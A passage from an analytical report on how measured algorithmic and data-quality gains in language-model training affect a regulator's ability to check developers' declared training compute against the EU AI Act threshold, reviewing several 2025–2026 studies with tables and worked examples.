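Tadepalli gave half the weight to running costs because the argument is about how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. That weighting makes little sense for training compute. The other three estimates average about twofold a year, but they end in 2023 or earlier and leave out post-training, so they are probably too low for the models a regulator would check now.

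The choice between these syntheses can change the result of a check. If a reference curve is one year old and a developer declares a tenth of the compute it implies, Ho's best guess explains the whole gap. The pooled estimate explains only a factor of 2.5, so the developer would still have to account for a fourfold discrepancy.

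## 2025 to 2026: experiments show that gains depend on the scale of training

Whitfill proposed correcting the bias in published estimates by having researchers assign the training methods themselves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The team, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained older and newer designs on the same web text and tuned each design separately.

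Most of the newer methods saved little compute. Two changes produced most of the progress, and the savings from both grow with the size of the training run. If that is right, a checker needs a different correction for drift at each level of compute, and some reference curves may need hardly any correction.

### A gain that varies with compute

Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. If an older method needs *C* FLOP to reach some loss and a newer one needs *C*/*f*(*C*), then *f*(*C*) is the gain at that scale. A single number fully describes the newer method's gain only if *f* is the same at every scale.

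That depends on the exponents of the two scaling laws. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as *C*^(−*p*) with the older method and as *C*^(−*q*) with the newer one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

gain = constant × *C*^(*q*/*p* − 1)

where *C* is the compute that the newer method uses. If the exponents are equal, *C* drops out, and the newer method's curve is a parallel copy of the older one, shifted to the left. If *q* is larger than *p*, the curves diverge. The gain then keeps growing as developers add compute, even if nobody invents anything.

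### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments on a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, retrained the model, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

| Modern component | Alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
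| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between layers, position encodings mark the order of the tokens, and activation functions are the simple non-linear steps inside each layer. None of the changes to these components cuts training compute by as much as a factor of two.

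The combined gain was even smaller than the separate gains suggest. The team built a "retro" transformer with four of the older components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.4 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. When they added the switch from pre-transformer networks, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Another passage of the paper gives 16.7 and 6.3, a similar shortfall.

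They explain this with an analogy to cars. A modern car with a Model T engine may run worse than a Model T did, because the parts don't fit together. Swapping out one part therefore makes that part look more important than it was. They also found that papers proposing a method report larger gains than later papers that compare several methods. A checker who estimated drift by multiplying the savings claimed in recent papers would probably overestimate it.

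The ablations leave out mixture-of-experts designs, tokenisers and training data, so the team relied on other studies for those. With them included, the total gain at this small scale is about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold, almost 300 times as much.

### Older networks against transformers

To look for the missing gain, the team trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) and transformers of many sizes and compared their exponents. The LSTM, the older design, was the standard recurrent network for language before 2017 and keeps a running summary of the text it processes. A transformer uses attention, which lets it draw directly on any earlier token.

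The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs up to about 20 million. Every model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, in passages of 128 tokens. The final runs took three days on eight chips. For each design, the team fitted a curve in which the loss above a floor of 1.9 falls as a power of compute.

| Design | Exponent |
| --- | --- |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
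| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a lower loss it needed 29 times as much, and extrapolating the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. The exponents differ, with *q*/*p* − 1 equal to 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

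The scaling exponents of the retro and modern transformers are much closer, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between the two as constant, which is reasonable over a modest range. If the two exponents held exactly, however, the gain would double between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP, so a difference that looks negligible in small runs can matter for models of the size a regulator would check.

Earlier work had mostly found that model design hardly affects the scaling exponent. A 2017 study by Hestness and others found the same exponent for LSTMs and another recurrent network, though a 2021 study of speech models found a steeper curve for transformers.

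### Rebuilding the earlier estimate

The team then extrapolated its curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute it assigns to 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total on a log scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to a transformer sized by the 2020 scaling law | 352 | 72% |
| The 2020 law to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, assumed equal at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
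| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Gains multiply, so each change's share of the total makes sense only on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the two changes whose value depends on compute make up 88% of the total. The figure for the Chinchilla rule was calculated from the published formula, without new training runs.

A 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is 2.1-fold a year, or a halving time of about 11 months. It still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from better data, better tokenisers, many small improvements that they didn't test, or errors in their exponents. Tadepalli converted the 2.6-fold gain in the third row into 1.1 times a year.

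The two studies disagree most about the transformer. In the March 2024 version of their study, Ho and colleagues estimated that it gave about a sevenfold gain, a fifth of all progress on a log scale, but noted that this could be too low. In the experiments, its share is almost three-quarters, which supports Byrnes's explanation of the eight-month halving time.

### The same models can gain 63% a year or nothing

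Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all have the same design but use more compute each year. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their gain over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays constant at a factor of two.

The 63% comes from the growth in compute. If the gain over an LSTM rises 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, and developers use 3.5 to 4.5 times as much compute each year, the gain rises by 60% to 80% a year even if they don't improve their methods.

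A checker therefore has to compare a new model's training methods with those behind the reference curve. Suppose a checker fitted a curve to dense transformers in late 2024. In late 2026, a developer trains a dense transformer by the same methods with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and declares 2 × 10^24. The curve gives the correct figure of 1.6 × 10^25. But if the checker assumes that algorithmic progress has halved the compute needed every eight months since 2024, the estimate falls to 2 × 10^24 and the false declaration passes. That correction would have been right for a developer whose methods had improved eightfold.

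As far as design is concerned, a curve fitted to recent models of similar design may therefore go out of date much more slowly than the long-run average suggests. When developers adopt a new design that scales better, the curve can become badly wrong within a year, and the error differs between small and large models. Measuring the LSTM's disadvantage at 10^15 FLOP and applying the same correction at 10^22 FLOP would have given an error of more than a factor of a hundred.

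*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, compares the rates of progress with growing and fixed compute, using the first version of the experiments. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if compute grew as it did historically, and 155-fold if compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The compute needed for a given level of performance therefore halved about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises the same experiments as gains of 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. Even the slower rate is too fast for a curve fitted to transformers, because most of the small-scale gain still comes from the switch away from LSTMs.

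### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, but the reconstruction applies their exponent at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the way gains depend on scale could change at larger scales.

The total efficiency gain is very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they kept the curve's coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, though this also changes the losses within the range they had measured. The paper's abstract gives a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the detailed reconstruction.

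The fits are tight, with errors of at most 0.001 on each exponent, so the main risk of error is in the experiments. Researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale transformers than LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap, as they did for stochastic gradient descent, which seemed to work poorly for transformers until researchers tried very small batches with high momentum. The team did tune the LSTM's learning rate at many sizes, and a two-layer version did worse than the one-layer version. Their transformer exponent also agrees with the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found in larger runs. I trust the direction of the result much more than the total gain, since the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variation the team tried.

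The team ran no experiments on training text, which is a more serious omission. It also tested no method from after 2023, so its results don't cover reasoning models. Ho notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. That is hard to explain if gains come from scaling up.

The gain from post-training might depend on scale too. Forethought argues that reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for correct answers, probably works badly below a certain size because a weak model gives too few correct answers to learn from. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

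### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues estimated from a handful of earlier studies that mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks, improve efficiency by at most a factor of about two at any scale. More recent experiments suggest that the gain grows with scale.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They tuned the batch size, learning rate and balance between model size and amount of training text separately for mixture-of-experts and dense models, then measured how much compute a dense model needed to match each mixture-of-experts model. The mixture-of-experts models' compute advantage grew as the share of active experts fell and as training compute rose.

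The formula fitted by Tian and colleagues predicts about a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP for a model using 3% of its experts per token. By my calculation from the published coefficients, the gain would be about fourfold at 10^20 FLOP and elevenfold at 10^24. Most of the runs behind the formula used between 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Tian and colleagues count only the forward pass, so all these budgets would be about three times as large under the usual rule, which also counts the backward pass.

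The prediction was tested with a larger pair of models, both trained on the same trillion tokens. One was a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. Their final losses differed by about 0.01. The mixture of experts used about a seventh of the compute and averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model.

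This is good evidence of a large saving in compute, but probably not of a sevenfold one. The dense model was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter, eight times as many as the Chinchilla rule recommends. A larger dense model trained on less text might have reached the same loss with less compute, which would make the saving smaller.

Other studies disagree about whether the saving grows with scale. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) also finds that it grows with model size and with the number of experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, derives the same exponents as for dense models when it counts only active parameters, so adding experts mainly shifts the curve sideways. A 2022 study by Clark and others concluded that the advantage disappears in large models. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to the study's fixed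 amount of training text, which left the mixtures undertrained.

If the gain is always a factor of two, a checker can correct a dense reference curve by halving its estimate. But if the gain grows with scale, as Tian and colleagues found, a correction measured in low-compute experiments would be much too small near the EU threshold.

### The Muon optimiser

For most of the past decade, developers trained language models with the AdamW optimiser. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models pre-trained with Muon, and repeats the common claim that it halves the compute needed.

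Measured gains are mostly smaller. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, a gain of 1.1 to 1.2. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) measured a gain of 1.55 for Muon on mixture-of-experts models with 270 million to 810 million active parameters. Their modification, which controls the size and direction of each parameter matrix separately, raised the gain to 2.0. The scaling exponents were nearly identical for all three optimisers, so both gains are parallel shifts, at least up to the largest runs, which used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

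Two other studies found that Muon's advantage shrinks. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) trained models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, using up to about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. As the models grew, Muon beat AdamW by less, while the gain from their own optimiser, ADANA, was up to 1.4 and held or increased.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) predicts from a fitted scaling law that Muon will fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The prediction is weak because, for a model of that size trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the published formulas give losses only about 0.002 apart, less than the fitting error of either formula (0.003 and 0.005).

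Muon's savings also depend on how developers count compute. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small language and vision models. Muon won every comparison on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models given equal training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of that time. The six-times rule, which estimates compute from parameters and tokens, ignores those calculations. A developer who trained a small model with Muon could therefore honestly report a clear saving under that rule but little or none in chip hours. This discrepancy should shrink when batches are large, because the optimiser runs once per batch.

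### Newer attention designs and residual connections

Standard attention needs a lot of compute on long passages because the compute grows with the square of their length. Hybrid models replace most of the attention layers with ones whose compute grows only in proportion to length.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 60 million to 760 million parameters and found that hybrids needed less data and less compute than transformers. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable, which again means a roughly parallel shift. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) also found that hybrids beat full attention at every level of compute tested. But a mix with seven low-compute layers for every full-attention layer did particularly well at high compute, and the designers used it for the larger of their two models. The best design can change with scale even when each design's curve is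 a simple power law.

Two studies from October 2026 changed the residual connections, which carry each layer's output to later layers. In *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), an ordinary transformer needed 1.30 times the compute of the new design to reach a loss of 3.00. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) reports an average gain of 1.58 across four model sizes, compared with 1.30 and 1.35 for two rival designs.

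| Change | Gain over the standard method | Largest models tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture of experts (Tian and colleagues) | About 7 | 0.85 billion active parameters, against 6.1 billion dense |
| Muon (Hägele and colleagues) | 1.55 | 810 million active parameters |
| Modified Muon (Hägele and colleagues) | 2.0 | 810 million active parameters |
| ADANA (Ferbach and colleagues) | Up to 1.4 | 2.6 billion parameters |
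| *Hierarchical Residuals* | 1.30 | 626 million parameters |

Multiplying all of these gains would repeat the mistake that the ablations exposed, but some can be combined more safely. Tian and colleagues trained their mixture of experts with AdamW, and Hägele and colleagues measured Muon's gain on mixtures of experts, so the two gains can be multiplied, for a combined factor of about 11.

A developer who used both methods might therefore honestly declare a tenth of the compute implied by a curve fitted to dense models trained with AdamW. This tenfold gap depends on the developer's design choices as well as the age of the curve, since some developers were already using mixtures of experts in early 2024. A checker who knows the design can choose reference models that share it, which removes most of the gap. The largest of these tests used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP for its dense model, so any correction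 at the EU threshold still requires extrapolating the results by a factor of more than 200.

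## 2026: better data accounts for more of the measured gain than better model design

The experiments on model design mostly compared designs on the same training text, so they leave out the gain from better text. The eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues includes that gain but doesn't separate it from the gain from better algorithms.

Patel and Han (2026) varied data and model design separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast. In their largest runs, replacing public text from 2019 with public text from 2025 cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 model design with the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7. If commercial models follow the same pattern, most of the drift in a reference curve comes from better data, which a checker can hardly see from outside.

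### Seven model recipes and seven text collections

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one openly published recipe for training a model and one public text collection. A recipe includes the architecture, the optimiser, the starting values of the parameters and the learning-rate schedule. The oldest recipe is GPT-2's and the newest is that of OLMo-2, a model from the research institute Ai2.

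The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger because it starts from scrapes of the whole web. Recent collections also use better filters, for example a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

Patel and Han trained models at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several splits between parameters and tokens, and kept the split with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same collection. All the models used GPT-2's tokeniser and passages of 2,048 tokens.

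Patel and Han compared models by their combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They could not use loss to rank models trained on different datasets, because each model has an advantage on text like its own training data.

### Reading a gain off the curves

To measure the gain from better text, Patel and Han take the score that a model trained on the older text reaches with a given amount of compute. They then find the least compute that reaches the same score on the curve for the newer text, and divide the first amount by the second. With UltraFineWeb, about 8 × 10^17 FLOP matched the score that took 10^19 FLOP with OpenWebText. A reference curve fitted to models trained on OpenWebText would therefore overestimate the newer model's compute by a factor of about 12.

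| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year (range) | Drift of a two-year-old curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) | 1.5 |
| Training text | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) | 2.3 |
| Both | About 15 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | 2.5 |

The ranges are one standard deviation either way, and Patel and Han think the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger because they could tune only a few settings. They swept learning rates at five combinations of model size and text, then fitted a formula for the other combinations. Their compute figures leave out the embedding parameters, as the 2020 scaling law did, and this omission probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they were.

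Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the text. The formula explained 88% of the variation in scores. A better recipe added roughly the same number of points whichever text the model was trained on.

The 2025 recipe alone cut compute by a factor of 3.7, and the 2025 text alone cut it by 12.0. Multiplying these gives 44, about three times the joint gain of 15. Once a model had the 2025 text, the 2025 recipe saved only a further factor of about 1.25. Patel and Han don't explain the gap. Scores may not rise evenly with compute, or the two improvements may overlap for the newest text and recipes, which an additive formula can miss while still fitting well on average. Each of the 49 combinations was also trained only once. A checker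 who multiplied separate estimates for text and design would overcorrect, as with the separate gains from model components.

The joint gain corresponds to a halving time of about 18 months, more than twice the eight months that Ho and colleagues found. Patel and Han list several reasons why they measured a slower gain. They fixed the tokeniser, chose one representative recipe and collection per year instead of the best available, and measured benchmark scores instead of perplexity. They also left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts. Most of their collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and they note that filtering can improve a fixed archive only to a limited extent.

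### Whether the gain survives at larger scale

The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens.

Patel and Han expect better text to matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits when developers choose its text carefully, while a large one can learn what is useful from a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. Patel and Han argue that this gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

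They expect model design to matter more in large training runs. Some changes, such as extra normalisation layers, mainly keep those runs stable and help little in small ones. They think design work contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable at all, which a comparison at equal compute doesn't measure.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study of text selection from Apple, partly supports them on filtering. Its researchers trained more than 500 models with between about 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP and tried keeping different shares of the text. Small models did best with the strictest filter. The best share to keep, in per cent, followed

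best share = 4 × 10^(−5) × *C*^0.25

where *C* is training compute. The formula gives 4% at 10^20 FLOP and 22% at 10^23. Extended to the EU threshold of 10^25, it gives 71%, and it reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25. Filtering would then save almost nothing for the models that regulators care about most. But that is an extrapolation over more than three orders of magnitude, and the study found a much more gradual shift when developers train a model of fixed size on more and more text.

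Other results suggest the opposite. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that ten passes over a strictly filtered collection can beat one pass over the unfiltered collection, which is ten times larger. At least up to ten passes, this contradicts Patel and Han's claim that repetition wastes the benefit of filtering. In addition, the Chinchilla rule calls for 18 billion tokens at 10^20 FLOP, twice what OpenWebText contains, so at larger scales the newer collections would gain an advantage from size alone.

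The best-known measurement at larger scale comes from DataComp-LM, a 2024 comparison of training texts by Li and others. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for its own filtered collection, DCLM-Baseline. Most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, at budgets of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Gains from text therefore seem to persist at a thousand times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs, and to come in jumps. A checker whose reference models were all trained on older collections would have seen little drift from text for years, then made a large error on the first developer to adopt the new filter.

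The experiment also ends in 2025, and OpenAI's more recent figures suggest that the trend has changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits a trend to the losses of models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. The losses fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. The trend combines growth in compute with better methods and better text, so it doesn't measure efficiency gains directly. A model trained on more code would also do better on this sample without necessarily improving elsewhere. Still, a yearly efficiency gain measured over 2019 to 2025 may be far too low for models released in 2026.

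### Millidge's argument

Before the experiment, Millidge (2025) had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data drives most of the AI progress that forecasters call algorithmic, meaning the part that compute doesn't explain. Millidge reasoned that few algorithms of the preceding three years had a large effect apart from reinforcement learning, which itself depends on suitable data.

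Millidge's main example is the Chinese model family Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes this almost entirely to more training text that matches the skills people test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares the effect to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, and to a child coached for years for one exam. Spending on data also fits this explanation, since Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

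Millidge relies mainly on experience in the field and acknowledges presenting no detailed data. Millidge proposes training old and new model designs on old and new text with the same compute, and bet "very substantially" that the text would matter more. Patel and Han ran a similar test at small scale, and better text accounted for more of the gain than better model design.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho found the argument plausible but incomplete. Some estimates of the yearly gain are meant to exclude distilled models and synthetic data but still show very fast progress, so Ho doubts that the argument fully accounts for the measured gain. Ho still thinks that better text explains the improvements in the year to February 2026 better than scale-dependent gains do.

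A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, gives an example of a large gain without distillation or synthetic data. Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, needed to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Cerebras-GPT used more compute even though it followed the more efficient Chinchilla rule. The commenter found no algorithm in the Gopher paper that obviously explains the gap. Better training text is a plausible explanation, though the comparison can't prove it. Because the older model was the more efficient one, correcting for the age of a curve would have made the check worse.

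### Better text leaves no trace in the model's size

The six-times rule multiplies parameters by tokens. Replacing poor text with good text doesn't change either number or the architecture. Comparing a new model only with others of the same design removes most of the error from mixtures of experts or hybrid attention, but not the error from better text. By Millidge's account, Qwen3 and Llama 2 would be in the same design group.

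The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A list of sources would help a checker spot a model trained mostly on code or mathematics. It would be less useful for checking how the data was filtered, because two developers can start from the same web archive and each keep a very different 10% of it.

The Apple study shows how much difference that choice can make. Its selection method uses a model to convert example questions from a benchmark and a sample of web pages into lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts are more alike. It ranks the pages by how closely they resemble any one question, then trains a simple classifier to pick out similar pages from the whole collection. The researchers trained each 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, using about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied only the benchmarks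 used to choose the text.

| Benchmark used to select the text | MMLU | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | Average of ten benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 53.0% | 50.8% | 25.3% | 56.9% |
| HellaSwag | 28.7% | 61.5% | 15.6% | 54.1% |
| TriviaQA | 42.2% | 50.4% | 48.8% | 58.7% |
| All ten | 48.9% | 59.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

These models are identical in design, size and training compute. Yet on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, one scores 53.0% and another 28.7%. Compute estimates from a reference curve based on MMLU would be very different for the two models, and a curve based on HellaSwag would reverse the order of the estimates.

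Selecting text for all ten benchmarks at once reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 compared with the best existing filters, and by a factor of 4.7 compared with no filter. The saving compared with no filter varied widely between benchmarks. If a developer honestly declares 10^21 FLOP for a model trained on selected text, a checker whose curve comes from models trained on unfiltered text could therefore estimate a higher figure.

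| Benchmark | Gain over unfiltered text | Implied compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 10.4 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 9.5 | 9.5 × 10^21 |
| MMLU | 5.2 | 5.2 × 10^21 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 2.8 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 1.8 | 1.8 × 10^21 |

With a tolerance of three, the developer would pass on WebQuestions and WinoGrande and fail on the other three benchmarks. The researchers suggest that data selection helps most when particular documents contain the relevant knowledge, and least when a skill depends on language in general.

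Benchmarks that the developer did not target give a fairer estimate of training compute. In larger runs, the model trained on text that targeted the ten benchmarks scored highest on them, at 66.5%. On 39 other benchmarks it scored 44.2%, while a model trained on text from the ordinary DCLM filter scored 46.3%. A checker using only the ten targeted benchmarks would conclude that the first model had used more compute than the second, while the other 39 would suggest that it had used slightly less.

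Tests for leaked answers won't find this kind of advantage. Selecting text with the benchmarks' published practice questions, which breaks no rule, worked about as well as selecting it with the real test questions (62.3% against 62.4%), and removing pages that overlapped with the test questions changed the average by only 0.2 points. Ordinary filters also target benchmarks, though less directly. The DCLM team chose the example pages for its filter by trying candidates and keeping those that raised benchmark scores.

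### Distillation and synthetic data

The effect is strongest when the training signal comes from another model. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained a small model to do three things: perform the usual language task, match a larger model's output probabilities, and keep its internal states pointing in similar directions to the larger model's. The output probabilities carry more information than the text alone because they show how likely each alternative is according to the larger model.

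DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's language understanding with about 3% of its training compute, by Epoch AI's figure, but it was only 40% smaller. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so the smaller size reduces compute by a factor of only 1.7. Most of the remaining saving must come from training on about a twentieth as many tokens.

Ho points out that distillation can lower the compute needed for an ability that some model already has, but doesn't by itself take developers beyond it. Distillation therefore matters less for the most capable models than for those below the EU threshold, which a compute check would mostly cover. It also distorts estimates of drift, because researchers usually count only the small model's compute, which makes a distilled model look like a large gain in efficiency. A checker who uses one of the higher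 yearly estimates may be assuming that every developer made an efficiency gain that only some of them made.

Synthetic data has a similar effect without requiring access to the larger model's probabilities. The developer has a model write text, such as worked solutions or cleaner versions of web pages, and trains on that. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are web text rephrased by a model. With the same model design and compute, the Apple team's model scored 60.8% on MMLU when trained on Nemotron-CC without further filtering and 54.6% when trained on an ordinary web collection. Some of that difference may come from other changes in preprocessing.

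### Which compute the EU counts

Whether these savings are real depends on whether the other model's compute counts. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers deciding whether a model crosses the threshold should generally count all compute that contributed to its capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

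Developers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. As worded, this exemption applies regardless of who generated the data. Developers can also leave out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, and the compute for experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something.

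A hypothetical developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were generated by a 400-billion-parameter model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating text needs only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating the trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Situation | Compute for the small model (FLOP) | Counted this way under the guidelines? |
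| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic text is public | 9 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Synthetic text is private and the developer keeps all of it | 1.7 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Synthetic text is private and the developer keeps one token in ten | 8.9 × 10^24 | Yes |
| The same, plus the larger model's own training | 4.9 × 10^25 | No |

The first two rows can describe the same small model, with the same scores and implied compute. The third model might be somewhat better because its text is more selective. All three lawful figures are below 10^25 FLOP, but the highest is almost ten times the lowest. Before asking about chips, a checker who finds an eightfold gap therefore has to ask where the text came from and how much of it the developer discarded.

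The compute figure also depends on which definition applies. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The developer in the third row could correctly report 9 × 10^23 FLOP under that definition and 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP when assessing whether the model crosses the threshold.

The Commission expects developers to document the assumptions and uncertainties behind their estimates, so the AI Office can ask for that documentation. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. If the Commission began to count the parent model's training, the declared compute in this example would rise above the threshold without any change to the model.

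## 2026: what a curve fitted two years ago can still show

Suppose a checker fitted a reference curve in December 2024 and still uses it in December 2026. Depending on which estimate of progress is right, its drift is anywhere from about 2.5 to 100. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of *r* each year, the drift after *t* years is *r*^*t*, and

usable period in months = 12 × ln(tolerance) ÷ ln(*r*)

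| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | Drift after two years | Usable period, tolerance of 3 | Usable period, tolerance of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han's small experiments on recipes and text | 1.57 | 2.5 | 29 months | 61 months |
| Four estimates pooled in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.5 | 6.3 | 14 months | 30 months |
| Perplexity from 2012 to 2023 (halving every eight months) | 2.8 | 8 | 13 months | 27 months |
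| The Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues | 6 | 36 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Anson Ho's best guess in the newsletter of Epoch AI | 10 | 100 | 6 months | 12 months |

With a threefold tolerance, the curve expired in June 2025 at the fastest of these rates and in January 2026 at the eight-month halving time, but it lasts until May 2027 at the slowest rate. With a tenfold tolerance, it expired in December 2025 at the fastest rate but lasts until March 2027 at the eight-month halving time.

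These periods are generous, because they are calculated as if drift could use up the whole tolerance. At the end of the period, an honest developer of average efficiency is exactly at the limit, so about half of honest developers fail the check. The tolerance also has to cover honest counting errors, which can reach a factor of two. That leaves a factor of 1.5 for drift out of a tolerance of three, and shortens the usable period at the eight-month halving time from 13 months to less than five.

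### Correcting for drift

Drift does little harm if its rate is known, because the checker can divide the implied compute by the accumulated drift before comparing it with the declared compute.

Nobody knows how fast methods have improved. A checker who assumes that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months will divide the two-year-old curve's estimate by eight. If methods have in fact improved tenfold a year, the corrected estimate is still 12.5 times too high, and honest developers seem to be hiding most of their compute. If methods have improved by only 1.57 times a year, the corrected estimate is 3.2 times too low, and a developer can declare less than a third of its true compute and still match it exactly.

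It helps to write the gap as a sum. Using base-10 logarithms, and counting the implied compute after the correction,

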